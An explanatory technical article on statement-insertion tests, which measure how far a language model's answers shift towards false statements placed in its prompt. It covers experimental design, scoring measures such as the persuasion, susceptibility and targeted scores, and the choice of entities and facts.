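# Testing whether language models adopt statements placed in their prompts: confidence, negation and belief

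## How a statement-insertion test is set up

A statement-insertion test measures how much a language model's answer to a question changes when a researcher places a short statement before the question. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its answers can draw on the facts it absorbed in training, which researchers often call its memory, and on the prompt, which is the text a user gives it. The researcher inserts a statement that may disagree with the model's memory and records which source the answer reflects. The results matter for ordinary uses such as chatbots that search the web. These chatbots have to combine what they find with what they learned in training, and a web page can be more up to date than the training text or simply wrong.

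### The basic prompt

A typical prompt reads "The capital of Slovenia is Oz. Q: What is the capital of Slovenia? A:". The model continues the text after "A:", plausibly with either Ljubljana or Oz. Ljubljana is the real capital, a fact most models will have seen many times in training, while Oz is the answer the prompt gives just before the question.

The sentence about Oz is the inserted statement, which the experimenter adds to the prompt to assert or deny something about the entity in the question (a named person, place or thing, here Slovenia). The stated answer is the one this sentence names, Oz, and it remains Oz if the sentence becomes "The capital of Slovenia is not Oz". The prior answer is the one the model gives without the inserted statement. Adoption means that the model's answer moves towards the stated answer. The term describes only the model's output, and further tests are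 needed to find out whether the model believes what it has adopted.

The one-sentence form grew out of work with longer passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer with another name, creating what they called knowledge conflicts. In one passage, the United States declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the country had fought. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, shortened the passage to a single sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. Because the prompt is so short, little besides the statement can explain a change in the answer. They paired every country on a list of 248 with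 the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts.

### Reading the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These next-token probabilities can change even when the written answer stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.85 and Oz almost none without the statement. With the statement, Ljubljana falls to 0.55 and Oz rises to 0.35. A model that always writes the most likely answer would write "Ljubljana" both times, although the statement had a large effect on the probabilities. The term "prior answer" therefore covers both the answer a model writes and the full set of probabilities behind it.

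A statement in the prompt conflicts with a model's memory only if the model already has an answer and the statement contradicts it. Experimenters who know a fact may assume that the model knows it too. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the Yu experiment on 31 models and tested this assumption by also asking for each fact with no statement in the prompt. The smaller models, including all Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), named none of the book authors correctly. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, the statement has not replaced a remembered answer. Models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85 per cent of capitals and official languages, so false statements about those usually did contradict a remembered answer.

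The form of the question also matters. Open questions ask for a name or a value ("What is the capital of Slovenia?"), and closed questions ask for yes or no ("Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?"). If the inserted statement is "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", a model can adopt it on the open question by copying the word "Oz", but on the closed question it has to make a small inference to reach "no". Closed questions also have only two sensible answers, so any general tendency of the model to answer "yes" or "no" will affect the result.

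### The design of Du and colleagues

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) presented the fullest early version of the test, used here as the running example, in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They criticized earlier work for mostly producing one number for a whole model, which could not show that some statements have more effect than others or that answers about some entities are easier to shift. They also objected that it used only statements chosen to contradict what the model had learned, although statements can also agree with that or concern something absent from the training data.

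Their materials came from YAGO, a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between entities. Each type of link is a relation: "capital" links a country to a city, and "alumniOf" links a person to a university. Du and colleagues took 122 relations and built the same set of materials for each one:

- 100 entities, half of them real and half invented;
- 600 statements, made by filling entities and answers into fixed templates, with 200 plain ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), 200 emphatic ("Definitely, the capital of Slovenia is Oz") and 200 negated ("The capital of Slovenia is not Oz");
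- four question forms, two open and two closed.

One of the open forms was the familiar question format, "Q: What is the capital of Slovenia? A:". The other was an unfinished sentence, "The capital of Slovenia is", which allows a wider range of continuations because "a beautiful city" can follow as naturally as a name.

Each entity appears in six of the 600 statements, two in each wording. For a question about Slovenia, the 594 statements about other entities serve as irrelevant statements. Pairing every statement with every question about every entity gives 240,000 prompts for one relation and about 29 million for all 122. Du and colleagues used the probabilities to compute two scores, one for how much a statement changes the answers and one for how easily the answers about an entity change.

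Du and colleagues ran the prompts through six Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text, a collection called the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often an entity and its true answer occurred near each other in that text and compare the count with the model's behaviour.

Two shortcuts in the design limit what the scores can show. First, to save computing time, Du and colleagues read only the probabilities of the first token after the prompt. That works for Ljubljana and Oz, but it would work badly for the statement "The capital of Costa Rica is San Salvador", because the true answer, San José, starts with the same word. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model write a full sentence and searching it for either city, while Fouilhé and colleagues checked their results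 by computing the probability of each complete name. Second, the original answer to the closed questions was always "yes", so when a model says "yes" after a statement, the test cannot show whether it is keeping to its prior answer or is just prone to saying "yes". Including closed questions whose correct answer is "no" would fix this.

The Pythia models are old, and they are base models, which only continue text and have had no further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The prompts therefore use "Q:" and "A:" to make an answer the natural continuation. The models were also trained on little text by later standards. Fouilhé and colleagues put Pythia's training at 300 billion tokens and that of Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025, at a reported 36 trillion. Some of the older findings do not hold for newer models. The Pythia models tended to answer from memory more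 often for countries that people write about a lot, but the largest Qwen3 model did not show this pattern. The scores from 2024 are thus a poor guide to how a recent chatbot behaves. The design remains much more useful, because nothing in it depends on the model being tested.

### The conditions of a full test

A single prompt with one statement shows very little about why a model gave its answer. If the model answers "Oz", the cause could be the claim, the confident tone, or the mere presence of an extra sentence. To separate these causes, researchers keep the question fixed and change the text before it. They vary the stated confidence, which can be hedged ("probably X"), plain ("X") or emphatic ("definitely X"). They also vary the polarity, which is whether the statement affirms ("is X") or negates ("is not X").

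| Condition | Text before "What is the capital of Slovenia?" | Purpose | In Du and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | (none) | Gives the prior answer | Yes |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Norway is Lima. | Shows the effect of an added sentence about something else | Yes |
| Hedged | The capital of Slovenia is probably Oz. | Shows whether expressed doubt weakens the effect | No |
| Plain | The capital of Slovenia is Oz. | Shows the effect of the bare claim | Yes |
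| Emphatic | Definitely, the capital of Slovenia is Oz. | Shows whether expressed certainty strengthens the effect | Yes |
| Negated | The capital of Slovenia is not Oz. | Shows whether the model registers the "not" | Yes |

Every version of the test needs a no-statement control, which is the same prompt with the inserted statement removed, because every other result is measured as a change from it. Any sentence placed before a question may change the probabilities a little, so the test also uses irrelevant statements to avoid attributing that change to the claim. In the Pythia experiments, statements about the entity in the question had a significantly larger effect than irrelevant ones for 95 to 100 per cent of the relations with open questions and 83 to 100 per cent with closed ones, depending on the model.

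Du and colleagues did not include a hedged condition, so they could test whether "definitely" strengthens the effect of a plain statement, but not whether "probably" weakens it. Testing "probably" may be more informative for recent models, because they adopt plain statements so often that emphasis can hardly raise the rate, while hedging could lower it a good deal. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five chat models on 450 factual questions, each preceded by one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the stated answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. Not every statement conflicted with what the model knew, since the same three models answered only 46 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly with no statement. But the rates stayed above 97 per cent even for the best-known third of the entities.

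*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), a later study, grades its wordings as low, medium or high commitment, with markers such as "maybe", "probably" and "certainly", and also varies whether the statement is affirmed or negated. Varying both makes it possible to test whether "definitely not" works differently from "not". Du and colleagues could not test this because all their negated statements had the same level of confidence.

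### Why no single response is always right

Early work scored the inserted answer ("Oz" in this example) as the right response, rather than the true one ("Ljubljana"). Longpre and colleagues studied systems that look up a document and then answer from it. They held that such a system should ideally give the document's answer, even when they had altered it, and they treated a return to the remembered answer as a failure to read the document.

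That view makes sense when the world has changed. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain, as Fouilhé and colleagues point out, and a model whose training ended before that match can only name the right champion by relying on the prompt. Relying on the prompt does harm when it contains a falsehood, whether accidental or planted. A bare sentence gives the model little help in telling an update from a falsehood. "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" could be a mistake, a trick, the opening of a story or the premise of a puzzle. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) give a less fanciful example in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, a statement that according to the latest census Tagalog is now the most widely spoken language in Austria. They leave open whether a model should then name German or Tagalog as the official language.

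*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments in which altered text changed models' answers about fixed facts more easily than their answers about facts that change regularly, although one might hope for the reverse.

The right response depends on the task as well as the fact. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models the same contradictory passages under different instructions. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with a passage that agreed with that knowledge and 33.7 per cent with one that plausibly contradicted it. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeable one. The model relied on the passage too much in the first task and too little in the second,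 so a general push towards either the prompt or memory would not have fixed both errors. These were multiple-choice questions about whole passages, so the figures do not transfer directly to one-sentence statements.

Jeripity Venkata found that the instruction made an even bigger difference for one-sentence statements. When told to use only the document, a single false sentence, all five models always gave the answer it stated. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini gave that answer in 6 to 12 per cent of cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 51 per cent and DeepSeek V3 in 71 per cent. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, which may explain some of the drop.

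An instruction of this kind determines which answer is correct. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) showed a model "The capital of France is London" twice, once with an instruction to rely on the statement and once with an instruction to ignore it. The model got credit only if it answered "London" the first time and "Paris" the second, so a model that always or never relies on the statement scores zero. The basic prompt about Slovenia has no such instruction, so a researcher who uses it can report how far the answer moved but not whether it should have moved.

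## Measuring how far a statement moves the answer

Researchers measure how far a statement moves a model's answer in several ways, from counting the prompts on which the written answer changes to comparing all of the model's answer probabilities. Two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. In an example with invented figures, a model asked for the capital of Slovenia with no inserted statement gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.90, Maribor (the country's second-largest city) 0.09 and Oz 0.01. A researcher then inserts "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", and the model responds in one of three ways.

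| | Ljubljana | Maribor | Oz | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | Ljubljana |
| Result A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | Oz |
| Result B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Ljubljana |
| Result C | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Maribor |

### Counting changed answers

The coarsest measure is the share of answers flipped, which is the share of prompts on which the model's written answer changes. If the three results came from three prompts, and the model always wrote its most likely answer, this share would be two thirds, because the answer changed in A and C. It changed to Oz, the stated answer, only in A, so the share of stated answers would be one third. The two shares are easy to confuse, and the rates Jeripity Venkata found for chat models are shares of stated answers.

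Longpre and colleagues summarized their results in 2021 with a memorization ratio, which compares how often a model keeps its prior answer with how often it switches to the stated one:

memorization ratio = prior answers ÷ (prior answers + stated answers)

A ratio of 1 means that the model never switched to the stated answer, and 0 means that it never kept its own. In the example, the ratio is one half because B keeps Ljubljana, A switches to Oz, and C is not counted, since Maribor is neither answer. A model that kept its answer once, switched once and named some third city 98 times would also score one half, so the ratio should be reported with a count of third answers. Du and colleagues adapted the ratio to single entities by keeping the question the same and varying the statement.

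Counts of this kind miss any change that leaves the most likely answer the same, such as the rise of Oz to 0.40 in Result B. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case, in which a statement cuts the probability of an answer from 95 to 51 per cent. But a fall from 51 to 49 per cent can count as a complete flip.

### The persuasion score

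The persuasion score of Du and colleagues compares whole distributions. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a statement s, a question q and possible answers a, the formula is:

persuasion(s, q) = Σₐ P(a | s, q) × ln [ P(a | s, q) ÷ P(a | q) ]

Here P(a | s, q) is the probability of an answer when the statement comes before the question, and P(a | q) is a reference probability for the same answer. For each answer, the formula takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, weights it by the first probability, and adds up the results. The total is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

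With the no-statement probabilities as the reference, the three terms for Result A are:

- Ljubljana: 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.90) = −0.33
- Maribor: 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.09) = −0.03
- Oz: 0.65 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.01) = 2.71

They add up to about 2.35 nats. The same calculation gives about 1.18 for Result B and 1.04 for Result C. The score therefore reflects the change in B, which the counts did not show. But B and C have nearly equal scores, although one moved towards Oz and the other towards Maribor. Nguyen and colleagues object that the persuasion score measures the size of a change but not its direction.

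The score also depends heavily on how improbable the stated answer was initially. Suppose the model had originally given Oz a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to Ljubljana. If the statement still led to the probabilities in Result A, the score would be 5.34 nats instead of 2.35, although the model would answer the same way. A high average for one set of statements may therefore mean only that their answers were initially more improbable.

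*Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper from Megagon Labs, describes estimating what a model already knows by putting a fact into the prompt and computing the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The reasoning is that a known fact should change the predictions little. Du and colleagues instead used the divergence to compare statements and entities with one another.

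### The reference distribution and the susceptibility score

The reference probabilities P(a | q) can come from two places. One is the bare question, as in the calculation above. The other is the average of the model's answers over all the statements in the experiment, where P(s) is the weight of each statement:

P(a | q) = Σₛ P(s) × P(a | s, q)

Du and colleagues describe their scores as a change from the answer to the question alone. In their equations, however, they use an average over sampled statements, which they weight equally in the appendix. Both Nguyen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe comparing answers before and after the statement, which suggests that their baseline is the answer to the question alone.

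The choice of reference can change how the scores rank. Suppose Results A, B and C came from three equally weighted statements. Their average distribution would be 0.38 for Ljubljana, 0.25 for Maribor and 0.37 for Oz. Measured against this average, the persuasion scores are 0.22 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.45 for C. Result C had the lowest score against the bare question, but it has the highest here because it differs most from the average.

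The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all statements, for one question about one entity:

susceptibility(q) = Σₛ P(s) × persuasion(s, q)

If the reference is the average distribution, this quantity is the mutual information between the statement and the answer, which means the amount that knowing one tells you about the other. It can also be written as a difference between two entropies. Entropy measures uncertainty in nats, and is zero when one answer has all the probability:

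susceptibility(q) = H(A | q) − H(A | S, q)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when the statement before the question is unknown. The second is the average uncertainty once the statement is known. In the example, the terms are 1.08 and 0.81 nats, and their difference of 0.27 nats is also the mean of the three persuasion scores against the average.

This reading fails if the reference is the bare question. The mean of the three scores is then 1.52 nats, and the extra 1.25 nats measure the change that the statements produce in common. Mutual information leaves out this shared change because it measures only how much the answer depends on which statement the model reads. If every statement led to Result A, the mutual information would be zero, even though every statement would have moved the model from Ljubljana to Oz and the mean score against the bare question would be 2.35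 nats.

The entropy formula also applies only to the average over statements. For example, Result A makes the model less certain, raising the entropy of its answers from 0.36 to 0.79 nats, but the persuasion score is positive.

The mix of statements also affects the susceptibility score. In the design of Du and colleagues, only six of the 600 statements mention the entity in the question. The average distribution is therefore close to what the model answers after a sentence about something else, which helps by removing much of the effect of adding any sentence at all. But the six relevant statements have only 1 per cent of the weight. If they scored 4 nats each and the other 594 scored 0.2, the relevant statements would contribute 0.04 nats to the score and the irrelevant ones about 0.20. The score may therefore reflect how easily unrelated sentences disturb an answer more than how readily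 the model adopts a claim. Researchers who want to measure adoption could average over relevant statements only and use the bare question as the reference.

### The targeted persuasion score

Nguyen and colleagues proposed the targeted persuasion score to capture direction as well as size. The researcher chooses a target, usually a distribution that puts all the probability on one answer, and measures how much closer to it the statement brings the model. The measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance. If the probabilities are piles of earth, this is the lowest total cost of moving earth until one set of piles matches another:

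W(P, T) = lowest possible total of [ amount moved from a to b × cost(a, b) ]

The researcher sets the cost of moving probability from one answer to another. The targeted score is the distance to the target T without the statement minus the distance with it:

targeted score = W( P(· | q), T ) − W( P(· | s, q), T )

The dot stands for the full set of answers, and P(· | q) is always the model's distribution over answers to the bare question. The score is positive if the statement moved the model towards the target and negative if it moved the model away.

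In the basic version, moving probability from any other answer to the target costs 1, and all other moves are free. (The printed formula for this cost has the direction reversed, which would make every score zero, but the explanation beside it is correct.) The distance to the target is then simply one minus the target's probability, and the score reduces to a subtraction:

basic targeted score = P(target | s, q) − P(target | q)

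With Oz as the target, Result A scores 0.65 − 0.01 = 0.64, Result B scores 0.39 and Result C scores 0.04. These scores separate B from C, which the persuasion score barely distinguished. They don't show that the original answer, Ljubljana, lost 0.60 of its probability in C. Computing the score again with Ljubljana as the target captures this loss without running the model again.

| Measure | Result A | Result B | Result C |
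|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flipped? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Place in the memorization ratio | Stated answer | Prior answer | Left out |
| Persuasion score, against the bare question | 2.35 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Persuasion score, against the average | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Basic targeted score, target Oz | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Basic targeted score, target Ljubljana | −0.60 | −0.35 | −0.60 |

The basic score can range from −1 to 1, but the model's prior answer limits how much of that range is available. In this example, a statement that the capital is Ljubljana can add at most 0.10, because the model already gave Ljubljana a probability of 0.90. A low score for such a statement is therefore weak evidence that the statement itself is weak. Negated statements have a similar problem, because "not Oz" doesn't give the model another answer to move towards, and the probability of Oz can fall by at most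 0.01.

Other costs suit questions where some answers are closer together than others. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to rate films from 0 to 9 and set the cost at the difference between two ratings divided by nine. Suppose a model is certain of a rating of 3, reads a glowing review and becomes certain of 7. With a target of 9, the basic score is zero, because the model still gives 9 no probability. The distance-based score is 6/9 − 2/9, or about 0.44. For answers in words, they compared numerical representations of the meanings, so that moving between similar meanings has a lower cost. This suits questions about what a word means, but it is less obviously useful for questions about capitals, where Maribor and Oz are equally wrong.

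The film ratings also provided evidence that fine measures can detect effects that do not appear in written answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model ten reviews of the same film, nine positive and one negative, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The distance-based score showed that the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. The ratings the models wrote did not show this pattern.

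Because targeted scores have a sign, movements in opposite directions cancel in an average. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked a model to place sentences from British party manifestos on a left–right scale, and tested whether a detailed definition of the terms brought its answers closer to those of experts. For sentences on social issues, the average score was only 0.011, but the standard deviation was about 0.31. The definition changed many answers, some towards the experts and some away from them. Reports of an average targeted score should therefore include a measure of spread.

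### Do the scores agree with the answers models write?

Du and colleagues tested whether the persuasion score is higher for statements that change a model's answer. They had the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model write an answer to each prompt, and sorted the answers into those that matched the statement, those that matched the original answer and those that matched neither. They then compared the scores of statements in the first two groups for each of the 122 relations. Scores were higher in the first group, by a statistically significant margin, for 59 per cent of the relations with open questions but only 34 per cent with closed ones.

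These figures are modest for a measure of persuasion. This may be partly because some relations had too few successful statements for a difference to show up. A larger problem is probably that the measure ignores direction, particularly for closed questions. The original answer to those was always "yes", and a statement that moves the model further towards "yes" scores the same as one that moves it equally far towards "no". Du and colleagues suspect that single words have an effect whatever the sentence means, with "definitely" encouraging "yes" and "not" encouraging "no".

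Closed questions also produce much smaller scores. In the charts of Du and colleagues, the axis for average persuasion scores runs to about 4 nats for open questions and about 0.15 for closed ones. Some gap is unavoidable because the mutual information cannot exceed 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of two, when "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. Scores from open and closed questions therefore do not belong in the same average.

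The same difference in scale complicates the test of reliability. Du and colleagues found that scores varied very little when they drew a new sample of statements or reworded a closed question, but varied more between the two forms of open question. Variance grows with the square of the scores' scale, so scores fifteen times smaller tend to have a variance more than two hundred times smaller. The low variance for closed questions is therefore partly a result of their low scores.

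Susceptibility scores were compared with each entity's memorization ratio. The highest scores fell as the ratio rose, as expected, since a model that keeps its answers should be hard to move. The pattern was weaker below the maximum. Scores for open questions generally fell too, except among entities with the lowest ratios, but scores for closed questions mostly rose. Chance alone could produce some of the fall in the maximum, because most entities had very low ratios and the largest value in a big group tends to exceed the largest in a small one.

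A low memorization ratio can also mean that the model never learned the answer for an entity. Du and colleagues point out that the ratio does not distinguish this from cases where the prompt displaced an answer the model had learned, and argue that the susceptibility score gives more detail about such entities.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the targeted score on 500 questions about official languages, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Basic scores were generally higher when the model wrote the stated answer. This is almost mathematically certain, because an answer has to gain a lot of probability to become the most likely one. More usefully, they found that some statements had high scores without changing the written answer, as in Result B. For a more demanding test, they collected 100 words with four senses each and wrote sentences that used each word in one particular sense.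 The average score towards the intended sense was significantly above zero for all but 7.75 per cent of the 400 senses, and scores towards the wrong senses were always significantly below zero.

### A faster estimate of susceptibility

The susceptibility score takes a lot of computation because the model has to process the question again with every statement. Liu and colleagues proposed a three-step estimate, called Fisher susceptibility, that needs no statements.

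1. A model converts its prompt into a long list of numbers. Inserting a statement changes this list by some amount δ.
2. If the change is small, the KL divergence between the answers before and after it is approximately ½ δᵀJδ. J is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly the answer probabilities respond to small changes in the numbers that represent the bare question.
3. The susceptibility score is an average over statements, so the next step would be to average over many values of δ. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the changes average out to zero and spread equally in all directions. The average is then proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of J, called its trace:

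Fisher susceptibility(q) = Tr(J)

For Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the sampled estimate took ten hours for 48,800 questions, while the Fisher estimate took 20 minutes. The Fisher estimate was about 70 times faster than sampling 256 statements for each question.

Liu and colleagues say that their assumption about the changes has no theoretical justification, so the estimate's validity depends on how well it matches the sampled score. Across the 14 models they tested, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 for open questions and from 0.18 to 0.47 for closed ones. Pooling all the questions gave 0.56 to 0.77, but these figures overstate the agreement because both measures are higher for open questions than for closed ones, which alone produces a correlation. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation was 0.55 for open questions, 0.19 for closed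 questions and 0.69 when pooled.

Sampled susceptibility was slightly but consistently lower for real entities than for invented ones, while Fisher susceptibility was about the same for both. Liu and colleagues suggest that their assumptions may be responsible. The Fisher estimate assumes a small change to the prompt, but adding a whole sentence is not a small change. It also treats every direction of change alike, which ignores the difference between a sentence about Slovenia and one about anything else. The estimate may be useful for screening large numbers of questions, but it doesn't use any statements, so it cannot compare the effects of "probably" and "definitely", or of "is" and "is not".

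Even the sampled score can support a different conclusion than a count of answers does. Across six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found average susceptibility scores of 0.54 to 0.62 nats on open questions, with no decline in the larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues counted answers about capitals and found that larger Pythia models more often gave the capital they had learned in training. The two results are compatible because the count used only false statements about the country in question, while about 97 per cent of the statements behind the susceptibility scores were about other entities.

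### From tokens to answers

All of these formulas assume that the researcher knows the probability of each answer, but a model gives probabilities for tokens. The first-token shortcut of Du and colleagues confuses answers that begin alike, and it can also raise the persuasion score when the answer hasn't changed. This happens if a statement leads a model to write "The capital is Ljubljana" instead of "Ljubljana", because the first token is different. This may be one reason unfinished sentences, which allow many continuations, give high scores. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Liu and colleagues found an average sampled susceptibility of 1.05 for unfinished sentences and 0.27 for questions in the "Q:" and "A:" format.

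A better method is to list the possible answers and compute the probability of each complete answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe how to do this for answers of any number of tokens, provided that no listed answer is the beginning of another and that the list covers every possible continuation. In their experiments, however, they also used only the next token to save computation. Their method requires a finite list of answers, so it does not apply directly to free-form text.

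Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which answer a model gave. With string matching, they let the model write up to ten tokens and searched the text for the remembered answer or the stated one. With log-probability scoring, they computed the probability of each of the two complete names and chose the higher. The methods agreed closely on how often models gave the remembered answer (a correlation of about 0.98), but less closely on how often they gave the stated one (about 0.73).

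The figure is lower mainly because models sometimes write a third answer. String matching counts such an answer in neither group, but log-probability scoring compares only two options and always selects one. In Result C, the model writes Maribor, so string matching records neither Ljubljana nor Oz. Log-probability scoring records Ljubljana, because its probability of 0.30 is higher than Oz's 0.05. The two methods tended to disagree more when Fouilhé and colleagues added text to the prompt, since that made third answers more common.

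The choice of scoring method also affects estimates of a model's prior knowledge. The smaller models that named no book authors under string matching still ranked the right author above a random alternative at least half the time under log-probability scoring. But guessing between two options would also be right half the time, so a figure near 50 per cent is not evidence of knowledge.

String matching also has faults. A reply such as "Oz is fictional, and the capital is Ljubljana" contains both names, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding which one counts. A ten-token limit may cut off a model that starts with a polite introduction or works through the question before answering. Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge that, with their limit, they did not test reasoning models under the conditions those models were designed for.

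Log-probability scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, so Fouilhé and colleagues studied only models with publicly available weights. For other models, a researcher can ask the same question many times and estimate each answer's probability from how often it appears. This works poorly for the persuasion score. An answer with a true probability of 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 tries without the statement, and if it then appears after the statement is added, the formula divides by zero. The basic targeted score avoids this problem because it subtracts one frequency from the other instead of dividing.

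## Choosing entities and facts

Models keep their remembered answers far more often for some facts than for others, so a result for one country or one relation is a poor guide to the rest. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, despite a false statement in the prompt, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the real capital on 80 per cent of prompts about the tenth of countries named most often in ordinary text, but on only 18 per cent for the tenth named least often. The share of remembered answers also varied by relation. Averaged over 31 models, it was 58 per cent for official languages, 30 per cent for capitals and 7 per cent for company founders.

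Even the direction of an effect can depend on the kind of fact tested, so a result for one kind may not hold for another. Further training after the base stage made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 5 points more likely to keep a remembered capital, but 60 points less likely to keep a remembered book author.

### Real and invented entities

The simplest way to vary what a model knows is to mix real entities with invented ones. Du and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent half of their entities, such as a person called Udo König, and left out invented names that appeared in Pythia's training text. A model cannot have learned facts about a person who does not exist, so the invented names show how it responds without such facts. The name itself may still affect the response, since a name like Udo König suggests a German speaker.

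In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores (the average effect of many statements on the answer) for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 with closed ones. The difference generally grew with model size, and the 70-million-parameter model had no significant difference for any relation. Du and colleagues suspect that in the remaining relations the model had learned little about the real entities either. They found weak support for this on open questions, where the difference tended to be clearer for relations whose real entities appeared more often in the training text.

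Nearly all the statements used to compute these scores are about other entities, so the result may only mean that unrelated sentences affect answers about real entities less.

Recent events are another source of unknown facts, and they allow realistic questions with real names. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on events after their training data ended. Without any added text, the models answered 1.3 to 10 per cent of the questions correctly. They got some right partly because a question about a recent event can concern an older fact. For example, one entry from April 2026 asked which office Justin Fairfax had held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. The date of an event is therefore only a rough guide to what a model knows.

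### Common and rare entities

A model should have learned more about real entities that appeared often in its training data. Du and colleagues searched about a third of the Pile and counted how often each entity occurred within 50 words of its true answer. The rank correlation between this count and the susceptibility score was −0.23 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This is weak, since one ranking accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

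Rare entities had both high and low susceptibility scores, while very common ones seldom had high scores. An entity's frequency can therefore help rule out high susceptibility if the entity is famous, but it predicts little if the entity is obscure. As with the memorization ratio, chance could produce part of this pattern, because few entities are very common.

The training text of most recent models is not public, so researchers use substitutes for these counts. One is how often people view an entity's Wikipedia page. PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 factual questions, includes this figure for each question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) used the 100 questions with the most views and the 100 with the fewest. Comparing extremes makes a difference easier to detect, but it exaggerates how much popularity matters across the whole range. Jeripity Venkata instead divided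 450 PopQA questions into three groups, covering entities with 27 to 492,490 monthly views.

Fouilhé and colleagues used the frequency of each country's name in a general collection of text. They counted a model as showing the frequency effect if the rank correlation between name frequency and remembered answers was at least 0.3 and the gap between the most and least common tenths of countries was at least 5 percentage points. Of the 31 models, 17 met both conditions. The 17 results are not independent, since six come from Pythia models trained on the same text and four from Qwen3 base models.

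Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no effect of frequency. It gave the real capital on 11 per cent of prompts about the least mentioned countries and 9 per cent of prompts about the most mentioned. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts so firmly that frequency stops making a difference. The effect would then be a sign of poorly learned facts. Alternatively, they suggest, the general word counts may not match how often the countries appear in Qwen3's training data.

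Poor word counts probably don't fully explain the flat results, because the same counts gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.72 for the four smaller Qwen3 base models, which were reportedly trained on as much text as the larger ones. The idea that larger models store even rare facts firmly fits better, since a larger model can learn more rare facts from the same text. Some of the flat results have a simpler cause. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the real capital for any group of countries, so the groups could hardly differ. With a different question wording, both it and Qwen3-32B usually gave the real capital.

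Countries also vary little in fame. Even a little-known country is probably better documented than a minor film, and popularity still matters for recent models over the wider range in PopQA. Jeripity Venkata had models answer a question first and showed them a false sentence in the next turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false answer in 95 per cent of cases for the least-viewed entities and 72 per cent for the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same drop, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 95 per cent throughout. Without the first turn, adoption was so close to 100 per cent that it hid the effect of popularity.

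### The recall check

Popularity is an indirect measure of which facts a model can recall. The researcher can test recall more directly by asking each model each question without the inserted statement and recording whether it answers correctly. Without this check, the small models that could recall none of the book authors could seem to follow the prompt over their memory, although they had no remembered answer for it to override.

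Lai and Huang ran the check on 1,825 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024. They then showed the models a passage containing a false answer, told them the passage might be wrong, and asked them to give the answer they believed.

| Model | Questions answered correctly without a passage | Adoption on those questions | Adoption on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 | 33% | 76% |
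| o4-mini | 1,139 | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,091 | 74% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 959 | 70% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 | 63% | 92% |

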